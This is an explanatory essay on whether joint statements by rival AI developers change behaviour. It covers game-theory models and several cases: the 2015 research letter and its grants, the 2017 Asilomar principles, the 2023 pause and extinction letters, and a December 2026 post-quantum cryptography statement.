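# What joint position statements by competing AI developers actually accomplish

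## What joint statements are, and how to tell whether one had an effect

A joint statement is a public text signed by competing companies or members of their staff. In artificial intelligence, the most important signers are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX since 2026). Since 2015, these companies and their employees have signed texts on research priorities, the risk of human extinction, the testing of new models and the speed of development. Most of these texts carry no legal penalty for signers who ignore them. It is hard to tell whether the texts change anything, because signers often do part of what they agreed to, but may do it for unrelated reasons.

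### Four kinds of text

The signers of an open letter address the public, a government or a whole field, and usually ask someone else to act. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, and urged them to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Another example is the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the strongest models.

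A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act in a stated way, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The signers usually address it to a government and set requirements for themselves, as leading developers did in their 2023 commitments to the White House.

In a shared research agenda, authors from rival companies and universities agree on which problems researchers should work on. They want other researchers to spend time on those problems and funders to pay for the work.

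Rivals can also found an organisation that continues after the announcement, as four companies did with the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The founders mainly ask one another for dues, information and continued attendance. These kinds of joint statement overlap, and a text that opens as a warning to the world may end with a promise by its signers.

### Why rivals sign together

Many companies publish safety promises alone. The usual explanation for doing it jointly comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote in 2019 while all three worked at OpenAI. Careful development costs money and delays release. If being first brings an advantage, a company that is careful alone falls behind, and its rivals then have a reason to spend less on safety to keep their places. Every company could end up building riskier systems than it would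 like, in much the same competitive position as before.

Askell and her co-authors count a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and as defecting if it lets that investment fall below it. In this narrow sense, two companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. The argument also depends on an advantage to being first, which they concede may be weak or absent in AI. They argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum standard. On this account, a joint statement is a stopgap for AI companies, which do not yet have such a minimum.

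Companies also have less public-spirited reasons to sign. A plea for regulation looks less like a bid for advantage when it comes from five companies than when it comes from one. Bad news embarrasses a company less when a rival announces it too. Signers may also hope that a visible promise will keep legislators from regulating them. An outsider can seldom tell from the text which of these motives the signers had.

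### When a signature can change behaviour

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to race or to hold back, where holding back means spending longer on safety before the next model. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for the two companies, A's number first. In a prisoner's dilemma they might look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
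| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each ends with 1 when each could have had 3. If both sign a promise to hold back, the numbers in the table stay the same. Even if A believes B's promise, A still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back.

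The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The table above becomes a stag hunt if a developer gains 2 instead of 4 by racing while its rival holds back, perhaps because an accident at either company would ruin both.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

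Here A and B each do best by matching the other's choice, so holding back together and racing together are both stable outcomes. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than one half, so a statement that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 changes A's decision from racing to holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 1 + 3*p* for racing, so racing is worth 1 more at every value of *p*.

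Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Many joint statements come close to that. Cheap talk can still do some good in a stag hunt, since a developer that means to hold back wants its rival to know. But a developer that means to race also wants its rival to hold back (it gets 2 instead of 1), so it also has a reason to sign. A signature is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless signing falsely would hurt the signer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, makes a similar distinction. It defines a commitment as a pledge about future action and a credible commitment as one that the other side believes, and it treats costly signals as one way to make a pledge credible.

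A joint statement creates common knowledge, which two private assurances do not. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose developers A and B each tell a regulator in confidence that they would hold back, and the regulator passes each message to the other developer. A now knows that B is willing to hold back, but cannot be sure that B received A's message. If B did not, it may still doubt A and race, in which case A would do better to race too. Publishing a single statement signed by both developers removes that doubt.

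Askell and her co-authors list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the tables. High trust means a high *p*, and it is the only factor that a signature by itself affects. Shared upside is the 3 that each company gets when both hold back, and shared downside is the poor result when both race. Low exposure means that a company does not lose too much if it holds back alone. Low advantage means that it does not gain too much if it races alone, and the two tables differ only in the size of this gain.

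So it matters which game the developers are in. In both tables, a developer that holds back alone gets 0. The games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it were sure that the others would not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation of 2026 a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any company that slows down alone risks defeat, but that is true of both games. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns states racing towards superintelligence, concludes that the danger is great enough to make the race a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

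Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make the answer depend on the size of the risk. In their model two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. The two economists condense the risk into one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

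- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not. (Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capability advances, as distinct from stopping.)
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

One worked case sets α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and sets the hazard at 0.9. By the paper's formulas, two firms that start level each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace for good, and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows down against a rival that never does, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once, and that 1.5% loss is enough to keep it racing. This is a stag hunt, so a believable statement could be worth a lot to both firms. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms earn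 more by racing together than by pacing together. Statements are then less promising than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a pledge to pace would go against the signers' joint interest, whatever it did for the public.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a firm can see its rival's models only after release. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. When risk is moderate, the firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. If it is longer, both would still prefer to pace together but neither can count on the other, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. The model has only two firms, and their choices don't affect safety progress, so its cutoffs shouldn't be read as measurements of the real industry. But it suggests that a promise to hold back needs some way for rivals to see what is happening inside each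 other's companies.

### How seeking more signers weakens a text

Suppose five companies, V, W, X, Y and Z, are negotiating a text, and a drafter has five possible wordings, each stronger than the one before. V would sign any of them. W and X would sign any up to the third, Y would sign either of the first two, and Z would sign only the weakest.

| Strength | What each signer declares | Who signs | Signers |
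|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety is important | V, W, X, Y, Z | 5 |
| 2 | It will test its models before release | V, W, X, Y | 4 |
| 3 | It will also publish the results | V, W, X | 3 |
| 4 | It will also let an outsider check them by a fixed date | V | 1 |
| 5 | It will also halt training if a model fails | V | 1 |

A drafter who wants all five names must take Z's wording. V, which would have agreed to halt training, then signs the same sentence as Z, and readers can't tell their positions apart. But if the drafter leaves Z out, Z may become a free rider, a company that gains from others' restraint or good name without doing its share. W and X may also be less willing to publish awkward results while Z publishes nothing. The weak text with every name on it is sometimes the better choice, though it is also the most likely to describe what every company already does.

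Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, in three rounds and on essentially the same terms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the companies had very different businesses and that some commitments made little sense for some of them.

### Routes to an effect, and four tests

A joint statement can lead a government, a foundation or the companies themselves to pay for work on the problems the signers listed. It can also set a norm, so that rivals who never signed adopt the practice because customers or staff have come to expect it. Legislators can use the wording as a template for law. They can also put off legislating because the industry seems to be dealing with the matter, and some signers may want that delay. Researchers can look for the first three effects in grant records, company policies and statutes, but a decision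 not to introduce a bill is hard to detect.

Four questions help to tell an effect from a coincidence:

1. Did the signers promise anything beyond their existing practice?
2. Did they set a date?
3. Did anyone check?
4. Is there a comparison with companies that did not sign?

If a joint statement promises nothing beyond what a company already does, signing it can't have changed the company's behavior. The promise also needs a deadline, because without one a company that hasn't kept it can always be described as not yet finished. The White House commitments were weakest on verification. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, they gave the public no way to verify what the companies did.

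Comparing signers with non-signers is a way to estimate what would have happened without the statement. The comparison can miss a real effect if non-signers copy the signers. Suppose the share of companies that publish their test results rises in a year from 40% to 60% among signers and from 30% to 50% among non-signers. Both groups gained 20 points, so the statement would seem to have had no effect, even if the non-signers published because the signers did. The comparison can also show an effect where there was none, because the companies that sign may be the ones that had already decided to act. Open letters and research agendas often contain no promise by the signers, so the money and laws that followed are better evidence of their effect than answers to the first three questions.

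### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. The companies said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. Both also promised that in the first half of 2027 they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

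The promise goes beyond existing practice because the companies had earlier planned to finish "several years out", though they did not give the old date. The new deadline is specific enough that either company could miss it. The companies said critical systems would move sooner, but they did not say which systems or when, and they did not name an outside checker. Anyone who connects to a public website can see what kind of encryption it offers, but outsiders cannot see the internal systems.

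Three days earlier, a larger group of eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had signed a much less substantial statement. The text, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), is two sentences long. It supports official guidance to switch "as soon as possible" and gives no date. We would expect this from the toy example, but the two statements also had different purposes, one to endorse government advice and the other to disclose a discovery.

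Other companies' deadlines are evidence against giving the 5 December statement much credit for Anthropic and OpenAI's new deadline. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in March, set a 2029 target without a joint statement. By August, Google Cloud had a first milestone in 2027 and wider goals through 2028, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*. On 3 December, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. Cloudflare was one of the statement's eight signers, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had received a briefing, according to Ma's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Still, Cloudflare chose its date two days before Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs. The discovery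 and the National Security Agency's 2 December call for an immediate switch probably explain all three companies' decisions better than the joint statement does.

Replacing weak encryption poses little dilemma, because a company gains from protecting its own systems whatever its rivals do. The other commitments of 5 December do require restraint. The companies undertook to withhold the methods and to strengthen the safeguards that keep their models from helping anyone devise new attacks, but these commitments have no deadline and nobody to check compliance. It is too early to judge the statement by its results, since the deadline for replacing weak encryption is the end of June 2027.

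## The 2015 research letter and the 2017 Asilomar Principles

Two of the earliest joint statements on AI safety came out of conferences run by the Future of Life Institute, a small non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded in 2014. In January 2015 it brought about 80 people to Puerto Rico. They produced an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and useful, and within days Elon Musk had promised $10 million for that research. Two years later, attendees at the institute's conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI. The letter seems to have had more effect than the principles, though much of the credit belongs to the meeting that produced it.

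### The letter and the Puerto Rico conference

Researchers from rival companies helped plan the Puerto Rico meeting, which ran from 2 to 5 January. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, along with Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission, so people could speak candidly.

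The conference "resulted in a set of research priorities", as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote a month later. He ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which helped to organise the meeting. The priorities covered law and economics as well as computer science. The Future of Life Institute then issued a call for proposals, reproduced in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, that divided the computer science into four problems. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity means making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't do something unwanted: a delivery program could provably take every parcel to the right address and still leave them all in the rain. Security concerns people who manipulate a system without permission, and control concerns how humans can stay in charge of a system once it is running.

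The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. Its signers recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explained the phrase by adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They attached a list of research priorities as examples of where to start. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and they promised nothing on behalf of their employers. A researcher at Google or Facebook could sign it without asking the company to change its plans, which must have made it easier to collect names.

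The company signers included DeepMind's three founders, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Horvitz, Norvig, Guruduth Banavar of IBM and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The academic signers included Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook), Geoffrey Hinton (who also worked for Google), Yoshua Bengio and several past or serving presidents of the main AI associations. By the time the journal AI Magazine printed the letter in December, more than 8,000 people had signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) lists the ten lead signers as the letter's authors, four of them academics and six from companies.

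### Did the letter bring the money?

Musk cited the signers as his reason for donating. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement of 15 January, adding that he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. Siegel (2015) reported the announcement the same day in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Kumar (2015), writing for the institute in July in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, likewise said that seeing such wide agreement had "moved" Musk to pay for the programme.

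The dates count against a simple version of that story. In *2015*, also written for the institute, Conn (2015) put Musk's announcement at the end of the conference, ten days before the public one. Tegmark called it the climax of the conference, according to SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide to his 2017 book. Musk attended and gave a talk on 4 January. If he decided in Puerto Rico, the thousands of later signatures did not influence him. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the letter still had just over 70 signers on 11 January, roughly the number of people who had attended the conference.

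The agreement among those attendees may still have persuaded Musk. Nearly all of them had signed the letter by the end, according to Conn, and some had not thought much about safety before they came. The letter put their agreement in writing, but Musk could have learned of it at dinner without the letter.

Musk probably didn't need much persuading. He had warned of "scary outcomes" from AI in 2014, and had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it because he wanted to keep an eye on the field, as Fortune (2017) reported. He was already an adviser to CSER, which CSER (2015) mentioned when it welcomed the donation. The organisers had hoped to find a donor, and Tegmark described funding for future projects as the "ultimate moonshot triumph".

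The meeting most likely produced both the letter and Musk's donation. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the letter, the research priorities and the donation together as the conference's three big results. Musk might well have given the same sum if the organisers had held the same meeting and published nothing.

The letter and its attached priorities document had a clearer effect on how the institute spent the money. The call for proposals opened by citing the letter, referred applicants to the document for examples of suitable research, and excluded work aimed mainly at making AI more capable. Without a list that mainstream academics had endorsed, the institute would have had more difficulty attracting applicants from outside the few groups already working on AI risk.

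One piece of evidence connects the letter to a funder other than Musk. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that added money to the programme, reviewed the results a year and a half after the projects began. Its staff understood that a programme director at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research, had contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then pressed the agency to include wording similar to the institute's in one of its calls for proposals. The reviewers named an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, as another possible effect, but had no specific evidence of a causal link.

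### What the grants paid for

Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million in all. Musk's contribution to the first round was capped at $6 million, to be spent evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, explaining at the time that it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On 1 July 2015 the institute named 37 winners. It has given the total as about $7 million, as $7.1 million and, more recently, as $6.5 million. The individual awards in its annual report add up to about $6.7 million.

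| Lead recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | How machines could learn human values | $342,727 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | AI that detects unfamiliar situations | $200,000 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | AI that acts as a human overseer would have chosen | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | When advanced AI might arrive, and how suddenly | $49,310 |

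All five had signed the letter. At least 14 of the 37 lead recipients are on the institute's list of prominent signers, and their projects received about half of the money. Expert reviewers chose the winners, and in such a young field it would have been hard to avoid funding signers. Still, an academic who calls for more research in their own area may benefit from it, so their signature is weaker evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice than a company's promise to delay a product would be.

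Most of the awards were small. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her award and $8,700 from an Oxford institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Bostrom's centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge, was the exception. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, he said the grant would let Oxford build the world's largest group working on the subject.

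After a year and a half, the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Those figures measure activity, some of which would have happened without the grants. Open Philanthropy's reviewers tried to estimate what the money had added, though they had not studied the projects in depth and said their confidence was low. They considered four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme. But eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and the reviewers thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. They suspected the same of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy.

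The reviewers had also become more worried about relabelling, where researchers describe existing work as safety research to win a grant. Relabelling makes it hard to judge any research letter by the funding that follows, because spending on a topic can rise without changing the research being done.

Some of the programme's most important effects may have been on careers. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sat on the review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten went forward, and four won grants that they would probably not have won without him. The reviewers thought it only possible that the work had increased Amodei's engagement with AI safety. In 2016 he wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an early research agenda, with two of the grantees, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, and three other people. Nobody can say whether they would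 have written it without the grants. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reports that Musk's programme continued in 2018, when the institute gave ten more projects a total of $2 million.

### How the Asilomar attendees settled on 23 principles

In January 2017 the institute tried something harder than a call for research. It invited more than 100 people from companies and universities to Asilomar to find out whether they shared any views on how AI ought to develop. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting:

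1. The organisers read reports on the benefits and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and merged the overlapping ones into draft principles.
2. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and then revised the list heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts. They wrote some new principles, improved others and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one.
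4. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle.
5. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

Suppose 100 people took part in the last survey. Any 11 of them could remove a principle, so the rule favoured wording that few people would mind. It did not ensure that anyone agreed with the whole list. Each of the 23 principles could pass with up to ten rejections, or 230 in all, so every participant could have rejected two principles without removing any.

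The effect on the wording is clearest in a principle called Capability Caution, which begins "There being no consensus" and recommends against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The attendees disagreed about how capable AI would become, but they reached 90% agreement on a principle that acknowledged the disagreement. Two signers interpreted it differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought researchers should assume AI would become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the literal statement but was bothered by what he thought it implied, that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that idea a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

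The institute published the list as an open letter, and 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others signed it, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The signers included Musk, Banavar of IBM, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

### The principle against cutting corners

The principle that bears most directly on competing developers is Race Avoidance. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reproduces its text: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Askell and her co-authors later recommended something similar as a way out of a race. But in 2017 AI developers had no agreed safety standards, so nobody could have shown that a particular team had cut corners. The principle also has no deadline and no one to check compliance. The signers signed as individuals, which left their companies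 free to ignore it.

It is hard to trace anything a company did to this principle. The closest example is OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. That promise is more specific than anything in the Asilomar list, and OpenAI's leaders were clearly worried about a race. But the charter does not mention the principles, and the worry predated the conference. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind also cooperated on safety, publishing a joint paper in June 2017 on training AI systems from human preferences. But such cooperation had other roots too. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership on AI, a forum for cooperation, four months before Asilomar.

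The principle's wording left signers such as Musk a lot of room. OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, was meant "to serve as a counterweight to Google", as he wrote in a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023). He left in 2018, partly because he wanted to build a competing AI company within Tesla, according to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024). By October 2024 he was forecasting that AI would soon outdo all humans combined, and his newest AI company, xAI, was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $40 billion. None of this breaks the principle, which does not require companies to stop competing. But whatever his reasons, Musk helped to start two rivals to Google, which added to the competition that makes cooperation on safety difficult.

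Comparing signers with non-signers doesn't help much here because the signers worked at nearly all the leading Western laboratories, which leaves no obvious group of similar companies for comparison. Still, the pressure to race did not go away. In September 2026, Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all backed a call to slow down.

### California's endorsement

In August 2018, both houses of California's legislature adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, in which they expressed support for the 23 Asilomar Principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. Kevin Kiley, then a member of the state assembly, had introduced the resolution.

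The resolution had no legal force over AI companies. A concurrent resolution in California states the opinion of the two houses and does not go to the governor for signature. This one created no duties, penalties or enforcement agency. California did not pass binding safety rules for frontier developers until 2025. Those rules require companies to publish specific documents and report certain incidents, neither of which the Asilomar list requires. The resolution is good evidence that the principles had become respectable and that legislators could endorse them without burdening anyone.

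### The earlier Asilomar conference

The institute's choice of venue recalled a conference in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The previous July, Paul Berg and ten other leading scientists had published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and said they would postpone their own. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee and write guidelines.

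At Asilomar the scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk of an experiment, and to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants, so a university laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding.

The biologists thus began with a specific restraint that colleagues could notice someone breaking, and their funder could enforce the guidelines that followed. The AI researchers of 2017 had no such restraint and no such funder. Companies were doing much of the leading AI work with their own money, so no grantmaker could threaten to cut off Google's or Facebook's funding. The NIH had the same problem on a smaller scale, because its guidelines did not bind privately funded companies and it could only invite them to comply.

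## Two letters of 2023: a six-month pause and one sentence on extinction

In the spring of 2023, two American non-profits published open letters about the dangers of AI, ten weeks apart. The first called on AI companies to stop training their strongest models for six months, and few people at the leading companies signed it. The second was a single sentence that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular action, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. No pause followed the first letter. Two European leaders read the second aloud in major speeches, although much of what they planned for AI was already under way when it appeared.

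### The two texts

The Future of Life Institute, which had run the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, organised the first letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research and a way to track large pools of computing power.

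The signers supported their request by quoting OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased computing power. "That point is now", the signers replied. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request was narrow. Companies could keep selling existing products, and most AI research could continue.

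The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the second letter on 30 May. The signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Request | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | No specific action |
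| Deadline | Immediately | None |
| Signers who run frontier developers | Elon Musk, who launched xAI that July | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |

Other signers of the pause letter included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, who had also signed the 2015 research letter. On the day the news broke, Fortune (2023) carried no comment from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Altman later complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Few employees of the leading companies signed the letter either, whereas more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026.

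More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement when it came out. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, Yoshua Bengio, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Musk and Wozniak had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that Meta's leaders had not signed either. Russell and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), signed both texts.

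The pause letter was better designed than the extinction statement in one respect, because a verifiable pause that included everyone would have reassured each company that its rivals had stopped too. But hardly anyone who could have ordered a pause signed the letter, and Musk, the exception, had no leading model to stop training.

### How the organisers arrived at one sentence

Dan Hendrycks, the computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave several reporters his reasons for keeping the text short. Many AI experts shared a general worry but disagreed about which risks were most serious and how to reduce them. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He told Meyer that people might also "object to small details" in a longer statement. A weaker text could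 attract more names, as in the earlier example of five companies choosing a wording.

Hendrycks also told Roose that many people in the field believed only a handful of their colleagues feared a catastrophe, when in fact many had said so in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express publicly without seeming extreme.

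Hendrycks began with a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and the text then reached the big AI companies. In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said the main difficulty had been asking people in the right order. Some would sign before any of their friends had, others would want to see two or three friends on the list first, and others seven. Hendrycks worked through them in that order over about a month, and he thought emailing everyone at once would have "completely failed".

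Suppose A and B will sign at once, C wants to see two names first, D three and E four. An organiser who emails all five together, with no names to show, gets two signatures. One who asks them one at a time in alphabetical order, showing each the names so far, gets all five. Nobody in the example changes their mind about AI, so a long list of names can appear quickly without any shift in opinion. But the example also suggests that the statement added something, because if Hendrycks was right, people such as D and E already held the view and would otherwise have kept it to themselves.

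### Why experts signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. The two students wrote the paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, 143 people in all, and offered each a 30-minute interview or an online form. Thirty-seven contributed, about a quarter, and the students spoke to 21 of them.

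Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was the wrong thing to ask for. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, AI in war, and the growing power of a few companies.

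Most hoped that the letter would get someone's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted to reach the public, or the developers themselves. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan doubted that companies would pause, partly because they didn't trust one another to do the same, which is the problem developers face in a stag hunt.

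The sample was tiny, and the students admitted that it was biased. Three quarters of the people they approached did not answer, and they did not seek out experts who had refused to sign. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May, when it was fairly clear that no laboratory was going to stop, so signers could easily say they had never expected one to. Hindsight doesn't explain Vardi's objections to the text, though. The study is good evidence that some prominent signers did not agree with what they had signed, but weak evidence of how many.

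The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of support for a pause. The count is also uncertain, since Struckman and Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 within two months, while the institute's page listed 31,810 in August 2026. Still, every signer who contributed to the study agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, and none thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market.

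### No pause, and a new competitor

In the six months after the letter's date, which ended in late September 2023, developers did not jointly pause and governments did not impose a pause. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call. Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down a little, but conceded that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

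In July 2023, about four months after the letter, Musk launched xAI, which PBS described as a competitor to OpenAI. This did not break the letter's terms, because the pause applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, but Musk had signed a warning about an "out-of-control race" and then joined that race. He may have signed out of self-interest, since a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. But he had been warning about AI since at least 2014 and may have meant what he signed. Time reported that xAI chose Hendrycks as its safety adviser.

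### Where the extinction statement turned up

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the whole sentence in her annual address on 13 September 2023 and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". Von der Leyen (2023) then called for a global framework for AI and an expert panel like the one that reviews climate science for governments. She also urged the European Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly. The Commission had proposed that law in 2021, and the sentence served here as an extra argument for a bill already well advanced.

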